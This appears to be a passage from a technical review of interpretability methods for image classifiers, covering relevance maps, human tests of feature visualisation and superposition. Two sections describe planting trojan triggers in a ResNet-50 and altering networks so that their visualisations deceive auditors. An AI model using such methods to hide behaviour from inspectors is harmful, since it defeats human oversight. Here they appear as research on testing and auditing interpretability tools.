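The activation is highest over pixel 4, which is black, and zero over the two bright pixels that caused it. Similarly, a detector for pairs of eyes might fire most strongly over the bridge of the nose. Attributing the activation at position 4 to the pixels correctly identifies the two bright pixels as the cause.

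The opposite mistake is to credit every pixel that could have influenced the activation. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives a simple example in which three layers of 3 by 3 filters produce a theoretical receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels. The number of routes to the activation varies widely between these pixels. In one dimension, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has 1. The middle 3 by 3 block contains 9 of the 49 pixels but about half of the routes (361 of 729).

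If all the weights are equal, the gradient is proportional to the number of routes. Luo and colleagues call the region with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. They tested their bell-curve result on artificial networks with up to dozens of layers. The width of the effective field grew in proportion to depth raised to the power 0.56, close to the 0.5 that their proof predicts. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the weights. They also report that the effective field of some deep networks grows during training.

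Effective receptive fields are usually averaged over many images, so they show the image area that typically influences a channel, not what activated it in one photograph. Finding what activated it requires a separate attribution map for that photograph.

Achtibat and colleagues show how much a pixel attribution map can add to example photographs. It was hard to see what the photographs that activated one channel most strongly had in common. Cropping each photograph to the receptive field of the most active unit helped. They then attributed the channel's output to the pixels and blacked out everything below 40% of the map's maximum. The remaining pixels were mostly orange and red, which suggests that the crops had colour in common.

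### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat and colleagues developed Concept Relevance Propagation, which starts from the class score and passes credit back to the pixels only through the chosen channel. The result shows what that channel contributed to this decision and which pixels the contribution came from. A map of the channel's activation, by contrast, doesn't show whether that activation mattered for the class.

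It builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the score back one layer at a time. If unit *i* feeds unit *j* through the weight *w*ᵢⱼ, it supplies *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ of the total *z*ⱼ that *j* receives, so it gets the same fraction of *j*'s credit, or relevance:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

Concept Relevance Propagation adds a mask to this backward pass. At the chosen layer, it zeroes the relevance of every channel except the one being explained, then continues to the pixels as usual. The forward pass doesn't change, so no activation takes an unnatural value.

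Suppose the score for "labrador retriever" is 0.5 × ear + 1 × fur, and both channels have an activation of 4. The ear channel gets 3 of its 4 from pixel A and 1 from pixel B, while the fur channel gets 1 from A and 3 from B.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance through the ear channel | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Relevance through the fur channel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary map, all channels | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

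The ordinary map is the sum of the two channel maps, so it can't show that pixel A mattered mainly for the ear and pixel B mainly for the fur.

The ear channel's relevance splits 3 to 1 between the pixels, just as its activation does. This is true of any single unit, because the rule below the chosen layer doesn't depend on the class. The class only determines the amount and sign of the relevance the unit receives. For a whole channel, though, the class can change the shape of the map. If the channel fires on both an ear and a leather bag, but only the ear raises the labrador score, the pixel map for the channel's activation marks both, while the map for its relevance marks only the ear.

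Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the difference with four channels in a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. Their activation maps for the same photograph look partly alike, but their relevance doesn't:

| Channel | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94, round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357, keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
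| 446, both kinds | None | Weakly negative or none |

The network used the channels to tell the two classes apart, although they might look redundant from their activations alone. The evidence comes from a few photographs, but it is enough to show that channels with similar activation maps can have different roles.

The brightest part of a relevance map can come from a channel that contributed less overall. For a photograph of a dog, the fur channel contributed more in total than the eye channel, but the combined map was brightest at the eye because the eye channel's relevance fell on far fewer pixels. Comparing channels therefore requires adding up the relevance in each channel's map.

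The same calculation can find the photographs in which a channel matters most for a class, rather than those in which it is most active. Achtibat and colleagues used this to trace a watermark on a photograph labelled "safe". One of the channels that responded to the watermark, number 361, also contributed to "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs often had similar watermarks. But the channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it would damage these legitimate uses.

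Before looking at other classes, the researchers set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. A relevance map alone couldn't have shown this, because it divides the existing score and doesn't predict what would happen without those channels.

The division *z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ can also produce extreme values. If a unit receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another, the total is 0.1, so one point of relevance becomes 100 for the first input and −99 for the second. Researchers prevent this with modified rules, often different ones for different layers, so the map depends partly on which rules they choose.

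*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies this method to a convolutional network that reads DNA and makes predictions for different cell types. Repeating the calculation for every cell type on the same stretches of DNA shows which bases contribute to each prediction through a given channel.

### Comparing the maps with bird features

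Making one map per channel quickly produces too many maps. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) estimate that Concept Relevance Propagation, applied to ResNet-34, produces about 8,000 maps for a single photograph. They use non-negative matrix factorisation to combine these into 10 maps.

To judge the result, the researchers used five species of waxwings and sparrows that are hard to tell apart. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's identification guide supplied two to four distinguishing features per species, which the researchers outlined by hand in 300 photographs.

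Each feature's score comes from the map that best matched its outline. The score is the area where the map and the outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If the outline has 100 pixels, the map has 150 and they share 60, the score is 60/190, or about 0.32.

Kondapaneni and colleagues report only a slight loss of quality with one thirtieth as many maps. They factorised only the maps with the highest total relevance, so the comparison is presumably between ten maps and about 300, not all 8,000. The small loss is encouraging because taking the best match favours the larger set. One of 300 maps is more likely than one of ten to fit an outline by chance.

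However, the score measures how well the maps agree with birdwatchers, not with the network, so a map that correctly marked a feature the network uses but the guide omits would score badly. Each of the ten maps also combines many channels, so it no longer explains any single one. Kondapaneni and colleagues partly address this by measuring how similar each combined map is to the original channel maps.

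### Giving every position its own receptive field

A unit in a vision transformer can fire at a position far from the pixels that activated it, because each layer can mix information from the whole image. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, therefore pair the activations at each position with a map of the pixels that produced them in a given photograph. They call this map the instance-specific effective receptive field.

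Their basic unit is the list of all the channels' activations at one position, which in inception4d would be 528 numbers. In a convolutional network, this list *v*ⱼ, taken before negative values become zero, is a sum of parts *v*ᵢ→ⱼ from positions in the layer below. Each position's share is

*μ*ᵢ→ⱼ = (*v*ᵢ→ⱼ · *v*ⱼ) / (*v*ⱼ · *v*ⱼ).

Suppose one position supplies (3, 0) and another (1, 2), giving a total of (4, 2). The shares are 12/20 = 0.6 and 8/20 = 0.4. A part that points away from the total gets a negative share, and the shares always add up to 1. The map for *v*ⱼ is the sum of the maps from the layer below, each multiplied by its share. The calculation works upwards from the pixels, where each pixel's map is the pixel itself.

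Treating the list as one unit avoids an arbitrary choice about how to combine channel scores. Suppose a method that scores channels separately gives one source (1, −1) and another (0.4, 0.4). Adding the scores ranks the second source higher, but adding their absolute values ranks the first higher. But when the list is one unit, channels at the same position share one map, which mixes floppy ears and fur again. To explain a single channel or learned direction, Kim and colleagues use its value as the target of an existing attribution method.

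They tested the shares mainly for building class maps, on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The table gives the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the object, and the fidelity, which is the correlation between the attribution of 200 randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the class score when those pixels are set to zero. LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM.

| Map | Inside object, VGG16 | Inside object, ResNet50 | Fidelity, VGG16 | Fidelity, ResNet50 |
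|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.416 | 0.382 | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.431 | 0.424 | 0.175 | 0.128 |
| LayerCAM, 28 by 28 | 0.435 | 0.423 | 0.199 | 0.135 |
| Sharing ratios, 28 by 28 | 0.566 | 0.579 | 0.206 | 0.142 |
| Sharing ratios, full resolution | 0.561 | 0.576 | 0.069 | 0.082 |

The new maps put much more of their attribution on the object than the others shown here, although another relative of Grad-CAM scored 0.582 on VGG16. The new maps' lead in fidelity is small, and the full-resolution map has lower fidelity than the coarse ones. The final step weights positions with Grad-CAM's average gradients, which can assign attribution to positions that the class score doesn't depend on. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about maps for a single channel.

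Kim and colleagues also tried to manipulate the explanations by changing photographs almost invisibly while keeping the class scores nearly the same. Their maps changed less than those of five other methods on 100 pairs of images. But for this test they gave every position in the last layer the same weight, so their maps no longer depended on the class. This removed one thing an attacker could exploit, which may account for some of the advantage.

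Kim and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment on CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions. They used attribution to explain features found by a sparse autoencoder, each a learned combination of channels. For each feature, they revealed an image's patches on a blank canvas, from most to least important, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Ranking the patches by attribution generally restored the activation faster than ranking them by how active the feature was at each patch. A version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation adapted to transformers did best, followed closely by integrated gradients.

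One feature in a late layer fired in seemingly arbitrary places. Its pixel maps marked three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the feature may represent the number three. Firing in such seemingly arbitrary places was rare in early layers and more common in late ones.

Enlarged activation maps are probably less misleading for a convolutional network, where nearby pixels have the most influence, but the same error is possible in inception4d because its receptive fields are large. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their maps identify causes, and the blank canvas in their test is an unnatural input.

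### When a channel is silent

All these maps have trouble with a channel whose activation is zero. The zero may mean that the photograph contains nothing relevant to the channel, or that evidence against the feature outweighed strong evidence for it. The gradient is zero in both cases because the ReLU, the step that replaces negative sums with zero, blocks it. Concept Relevance Propagation also assigns the channel no relevance, since an activation of zero contributes nothing to the next layer.

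The first remedy is to explain the sum before the ReLU. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, go further and separate what excites a feature from what inhibits it. They multiply each activation *hᵢ* in an earlier layer by its gradient, then add up the positive and negative products separately:

*E*⁺ = the sum of all positive *hᵢ* · ∂*t*/∂*hᵢ*,

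*E*⁻ = the size of the sum of all negative *hᵢ* · ∂*t*/∂*hᵢ*.

If the products add up to the target, then *t* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻. A plain patch of sky might give 0 − 0 = 0, and a more complicated image might give 5 − 5.5 = −0.5. The channel outputs zero for both, but in the second image inhibition stopped it from firing. Hamblin and colleagues call images with large values of both *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ maximally tense. They prefer these images to the ones with the most negative *t*, because the network turns every negative *t* into zero.

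The main example is channel 379 in GoogLeNet's layer inception3b, which other researchers had identified as a curve detector. In some tense images, one curve excited the channel and another, in a different place, inhibited it. A heatmap with separate colours for *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ shows this clearly. In other tense images, the excitation and inhibition came from the same position through different channels of the layer below. The heatmap then marks one region for both, so it can't show which features of the region excited the channel and which inhibited it.

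For such cases, Hamblin and colleagues alter the photograph to strengthen either the exciting or the inhibiting activations, as in feature accentuation. They can also start from noise instead of the photograph.

The separation depends on the assumption that the products add up to the target. Hamblin and colleagues tested this in several networks by correlating the sums with the scores of 20 random classes over the ImageNet validation photographs. The correlation was almost perfect for most layers but fell drastically at the pixels, and batch normalisation also weakened it. This supports separating the two effects in an intermediate layer before making a pixel map. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the sum is right for every photograph, and the test used class scores as targets rather than inner channels.

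Large values of *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ can also be misleading, because an image can look tense without containing anything relevant to the channel's feature. A network may represent more features than a layer has channels, so that unrelated features partly overlap. An unrelated image may then excite the channel by accident, and the network may have learned inhibition just to cancel this interference.

The signs in these maps also differ in meaning from those in Concept Relevance Propagation, because a negative sign here marks inhibition of the channel rather than evidence against the class. For example, something in a photograph of a remote control excited keyboard channel 357, but the channel's activity lowered the "remote control" score.

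### Do the faults of pixel attribution return?

Explaining channels with pixel maps fully brings back some of the problems that made researchers turn to channels. The map for a floppy-ear channel marks the ear, and the map for a fur channel may mark the same pixels. The map shows where the channel's evidence was, but not which property of those pixels the channel responded to.

A map may also depend more on the photograph than on what the network has learned. In Clark and colleagues' watermark test, maps from two variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation barely reflected whether the networks had learned to use the watermark. Those maps explained class scores, but Concept Relevance Propagation uses the same kind of rule in the layers below the channel, so its channel maps may have the same problem.

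Pixel attribution's other faults are smaller for a single channel than for a class score, especially in early layers. The method works back through fewer layers, so it has fewer chances to amplify noise. Fewer parts of the image can also substitute for one another. A class score may stay high when one ear is hidden because the other is still visible, but a single activation over the left ear usually depends much less on the right one.

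The fill-in problem is smaller too. With GoogLeNet's published dimensions, a unit in inception3b has a theoretical receptive field 91 pixels wide, which covers about a sixth of the photograph's area. Pixels outside that square don't affect the unit's activation, so the choice of fill matters only inside it. In inception4d the theoretical receptive field is wider than the photograph, so this advantage disappears.

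A pixel map for a local target is also easier to check. A researcher can blur the pixels that the map marks, measure how far the activation falls, and compare this with the fall from blurring equally large patches elsewhere in the receptive field. If the activation falls about as far in both cases, the map doesn't show what the channel was responding to. Patches at a similar distance from the centre make the fairest comparison, because central pixels tend to have more influence whatever they show.

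## Do these explanations tell people what a channel detects?

Blurring the pixels that a map marks tests the map against the network. It doesn't test whether a person who has seen the map, or a set of example images, now understands the channel. To find that out, researchers have people predict what the channel will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the utility of an explanation as

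utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

The subtraction matters because people can often guess quite well with no explanation at all.

### Recognising which photograph activates a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs, one that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strong one. Beside the pair, participants saw nine images with extremely high activations for that channel and nine with extremely low ones. In some trials these 18 images were generated with the Fourier method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and in others they were ImageNet photographs.

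Without examples, the ten participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They got 82% right with generated pictures and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who got 72% right with generated pictures and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their readable pictures were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

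Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the test questions are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. But the similarity also lets people answer correctly without understanding the channel. If the examples for a floppy-ear channel are all brown dogs on grass, and the choice is between another brown dog on grass and a truck, people can choose correctly without noticing the ears. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could, so both scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

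Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tried harder versions of the task on two networks. They kept the same extreme examples but took the question photographs from less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. This is a small change, since only 1% of photographs activate the channel more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Yet accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated pictures.

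The activations had a smooth distribution with a single peak, so the researchers expected the less extreme photographs to activate a channel for the same reasons as the most extreme ones. But a channel that responds strongly to dogs' ears and moderately to leather bags could produce the same distribution. Either way, people who had seen only the most extreme photographs could not predict the channel's ordinary behaviour well.

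### Are newer networks easier to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the 2023 study mainly to compare networks. A larger network could in principle give each feature its own unit, which would make the units easier to interpret. The study covered 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some of the networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and about 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

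With photographs as examples, people got roughly 80% right for every network in the easy version of the task. They scored no higher on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and somewhat lower on the ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied much more between units within one network than between networks. Generated pictures helped people more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial patterns than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped more.

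The researchers didn't generate pictures for the vision transformers because they didn't trust the available method. They also couldn't test the largest vision model of the time because its weights were not public. The results therefore rule out an automatic improvement over the range tested, but provide little evidence about the much larger models that came later. The researchers also assumed that a single unit is the right thing to explain.

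### Predicting the effect of hiding a patch

Supporters of generated pictures argue that these pictures separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. If so, someone who has seen the pictures should be able to predict which part of a photograph the channel depends on. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with GoogLeNet.

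The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a plain colour. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Fifty crowd workers did the task for each kind of example image, and the first two authors also did it as experts.

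| Example images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Generated pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs with all but the decisive patch blurred | 66% | 70% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for generated pictures.) The utility of the generated pictures is about 7 percentage points, and the other examples were about as useful. So the study found no sign that generated pictures are better than the other examples at showing what causes the activation. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would score 63% without any examples.

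The row for blurred photographs suggests that the task may be partly to blame. Those examples show exactly which patch mattered, but they didn't help more than the others. A square of that size can hide an ear along with half the head, and in some photographs the two squares had similar effects on the activation. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more. The highest achievable score may therefore be well below 100%, which would make real differences between the kinds of example harder to see.

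### Finding a planted fault

People may want an explanation to help them find mistakes in a network. This is hard to test with ordinary mistakes, because nobody knows in advance what they are. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network return a particular wrong class when a trigger is present. They did this by training the network further on data in which a small share of the images were altered or relabelled, for instance one in 3,000 for each patch trigger.

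| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

They then used nine tools that generate or assemble images meant to make the model choose the wrong class. For each tool, 100 people saw its ten best images per fault and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. Averaged over the 12 faults, people scored below 50% with each individual tool. Another 100 people who saw images from all nine tools scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. People could not reliably identify the style triggers with any tool.

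Pictures made with the Fourier method were among the least useful, which fits the finding by Fel and colleagues that the method works poorly on many networks later than GoogLeNet. The most successful tools included two that make adversarial patches with an image generator and one that searches for natural images whose activations resemble those of such patches. Another tool that did well maximises the class score using a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

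One comparison closely follows the full procedure of explaining a class by its channels. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, picked the ten that raised the wrong class's score most, and generated pictures of those ten. People did worse with these pictures than with pictures of the class output itself. The researchers suspect that several neurons together detect a trigger and that many of the ten were irrelevant to it. The selection may also have missed relevant neurons, because it used validation photographs, which rarely contain a smiley. A neuron that responds only to the smiley has zero activation on photographs without one, so doubling its activation doesn't change the class's score.

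They also tested 16 pixel attribution tools without participants. They gave each tool an image that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well its map matched the patch. Many of the tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which is a poor result because having that image is a large head start. However, the test doesn't measure how often people would find the trigger with such a map. A map that marked only the smiley's eyes would match the patch badly but could still reveal the trigger.

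Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn planted associations unusually strongly, which probably makes them easier to find than real faults. Choosing from eight options is also easier than naming a trigger unprompted. With only 12 faults, the rankings of the tools may depend on which faults the researchers planted.

### Passing one test and failing another

People need different knowledge for each of the three kinds of test. Suppose the generated picture for a floppy-ear channel looks like a vague brown dog. People can use it to choose a spaniel over a truck, so it does well on a recognition test, but it doesn't help them decide whether covering the ear or the muzzle will lower the activation more. A different picture might show only the ear, but as a swirl of brown flaps that few people can recognize. That picture would show more accurately what activates the channel but do worse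 on the recognition test.

Photographs can miss planted faults. If no photograph in the collection contains a smiley, the strongest examples for the "bullfrog" output will just be bullfrogs. These examples predict the network's response to ordinary photographs very well, but they can't reveal the fault. A generated image can, because the search isn't limited to existing photographs. This is the best reason to keep generating images even though photographs do better at recognition.

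People can also find a fault without understanding any channel. Someone may learn from an adversarial patch that smileys make the network answer "bullfrog" without knowing which neurons detect smileys or how to repair the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore defines a separate debugging utility, the increase in the chance that someone fixes an error. Casper and colleagues measured only whether people identified what triggered the error.

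### Networks built to mislead

In all these tests, the network is at least not designed to deceive. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered trained networks so that generated pictures showed something unrelated to the units' normal behaviour. Their first method uses the fact that a search for a picture starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. They trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from such a search, then combined it with a feather unit *F* and a donut unit *D*:

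*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*),

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)),

*A* = *B* + *C*.

Here *k* is a large constant, say 100. Suppose *F* is 5 and *D* is 3. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0, *C* is 5, and the new unit *A* copies the feather unit. During a search for a picture, *E* is 0, so *B* is 3, *C* is 0, and *A* copies the donut unit. The search therefore produces a donut, even though *A* acts as a feather detector on every photograph.

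The researchers did this for a whole layer of GoogLeNet, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the pictures show any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa.

Their second method needs no classifier. Generated pictures activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph, so they added a component that outputs zero for ordinary activations and dominates the output at extreme ones. The generated pictures for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then became nearly identical, and accuracy didn't change.

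Few people would build such a network, but a company that wanted to hide something from an outside auditor could. Using photographs instead isn't a complete defence. Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that someone can also manipulate which photographs activate a channel most strongly.

### Do generated pictures take the same route?

Ordinary networks, like the altered ones, might process generated pictures differently from photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues generated pictures for GoogLeNet's class outputs and compared the activations they caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

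The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a generated cat resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the generated pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion may be too strong. Photographs of cats share sofas, carpets and indoor light as well as paws and whiskers. A picture that isolates the cat features should leave out the rest, so some loss of similarity would be a sign that it works. But this can hardly explain a similarity near 0 in the middle layers, where the network should already respond to paws and whiskers. The test also used pictures of class outputs, so it doesn't measure how faithful pictures of inner channels are. In a similar comparison, feature accentuation, which starts from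 a photograph, produced activations much closer to natural ones.

### What two extreme images can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how accurately perfect pictures could predict a unit's activation on other images. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and that those activations are, say, 10 and 0. Guessing 5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 5. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any such method, some network with the same two extreme images and activations makes the prediction wrong by at least 5 for some image.

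These explanations can't even guarantee that people can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Knowing that the function is convex or always increases doesn't help. The guarantees hold for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input.

The proof concerns the worst case, and trained channels aren't arbitrary functions. People in the recognition test got 82% right with generated pictures, which would be impossible if the extremes carried no information about other images. Photographs have the same problem as generated pictures, since nine photographs with extreme activations also leave most of the function undetermined. The theorem does explain why looking at the extremes can't confirm a label without also checking images with intermediate activations.

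### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept much of this. Borowski and colleagues describe researchers such as Olah as treating a network the way a natural scientist treats an organism, studying it at length and holding to a claim until evidence refutes it. On this view, a picture only suggests what a channel might detect, and the evidence comes from later experiments. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend the pictures for exploration but advise against using them for confirmation.

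The work on CoinRun provides a successful example of labeling a feature. Image patches suggested the label "buzzsaw", and the editing experiment then supported it. The label would have been worth testing however the researchers had come up with it.

This is a good answer to the theorem and to the worry about misleading pictures, if someone does the experiments. If the picture for the disguised feather unit shows a donut, photographs of donuts will fail to activate the unit and the researcher will drop the label, but still won't know that the unit detects feathers. A method that often suggests wrong labels wastes time, and in the recognition test people gave better answers sooner when they used photographs.

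The experiment also has to test the specific claim being made. Removing a channel tests whether the network needs it, but the channel's label could still be wrong. If a channel labeled "floppy ear" responds to any drooping shape, removing it may still make the network worse at recognizing labradors. Edited or new images can test the label more directly.

### Descriptions written by a program

Testing every channel with people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that their test would cost about $25,000 for GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units. Programs can now write a short description of each unit, such as "floppy ears", but somebody still has to score the descriptions.

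The usual way to test a description of a unit is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of what goes wrong. The unit is active for images of two dogs and a cat but not for images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right description is "pet".

| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | Images that do both, out of those that do either |
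|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual test measures only recall, the first column, so "animal" gets a perfect score. Precision, the second column, is no better on its own, because "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores. Only the last column singles out "pet".

From this they developed two checks for scoring measures. One randomly removes half of a correct description's labels, making the description too specific, and the other adds labels, making it too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tested, only five passed, including the one in the last column and the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the described concept across all images.

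The same group then used correlation in a study with crowd workers, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Labelling every ImageNet validation photograph for a single description would have cost about $600. The group reduced this to $0.72 by choosing 90 photographs likely to affect the correlation and weighting the answers to correct for this selection. The workers rated descriptions from five programs for 100 units in a late layer of each of two networks.

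| Program | How it finds a description | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to words with an image–text model | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model summarises the strongest images | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label that best separates high activations | 0.13 | 0.08 |
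| MAIA | A language model runs its own experiments, including image edits | 0.12 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. The true values are probably somewhat higher, since the workers mislabelled about 13% of images in a trial run. Each description also had to name a single concept, which can't fully describe a unit that responds to several. Still, the scores are too low to treat such a description as a summary of what a unit does.

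The programs based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is because the programs rely mainly on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of the descriptions varies more from unit to unit. MAIA's experiments didn't give it an advantage, although using it to describe 100 units of the ResNet-50 cost $65.

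The ranking is open to some doubt because SigLIP, an image–text model, helped to produce the winning descriptions and also helped to choose the photographs that the workers rated. The table uses the workers' ratings without SigLIP's judgement of the images, which removes one possible source of bias but not the effect of how the photographs were chosen. Another reason for doubt is that Oikarinen and Weng developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect.

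### Scoring by simulation and by new images

A program can also score a description by using it to predict the activation for each image, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used this method on a model that processes images and text. The program's descriptions of visual neurons scored 0.148 when based on strongly activating samples and 0.132 when based on random ones. Using the strongest samples therefore improved the score only slightly, but the test images all came from each neuron's top 20, and distinguishing very strong activations from slightly weaker ones is harder than distinguishing strong from weak.

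*LINE* (2026) has a language model propose descriptions in several rounds and keeps a scoreboard of how strongly the unit responds to each. One of its scoring functions is the average activation for the proposed concept. In the example with six animals, "dog", "cat" and "pet" would all get the same average if the unit responded equally to the three pet images, so a description that is too narrow can score as well as the correct one.

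In the most demanding recent test, a neuroscience study called *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described in words what excites and what suppresses neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They gave the descriptions to an image generator and used digital twins, computer models of the recorded neurons, to measure the responses to the images. In visual area V4, images based on the exciting descriptions drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Images based on the suppressing descriptions pushed 97.6% of the neurons below the 5th percentile.

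Generating new images from a description is a real intervention, and it would work for a classifier's channels too. It would show that the label "donut" is wrong for the disguised feather unit, provided that the generated donuts look enough like photographs. But it measures precision, which is how reliably the unit responds to images that fit the description. If the pet unit were described as "dog", the generator would produce dogs, and the unit would respond to all of them. To discover that the description is too narrow, a researcher also has to look for activating images that it doesn't cover, such as the cat.

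## What if a channel has no single meaning?

A description such as "pet" can only be right if the channel responds to one kind of thing. Many channels respond to several, and researchers call these channels polysemantic. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) discusses two examples from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. One channel in inception3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Another, in an earlier layer, responds to brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns.

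A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by storing them as overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of channels, such as 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

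The overlap causes interference, because one feature makes others look slightly present. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together, and replacing negative sums with zero removes some of it. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. Polysemantic channels don't prove superposition, because a network with enough channels to give each feature its own could still spread each feature over several. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic channels.

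### Three features in two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels and stores three features in them.

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Fur | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A photograph of a labrador contains the ear feature at strength 2 and the fur feature at strength 5. Channel 1 has an activation of 2 + 5 × 0.6 = 5, and channel 2 has 5 × 0.8 = 4. Someone who labelled the channels "floppy ear" and "wheel" would conclude that the network detected a wheel.

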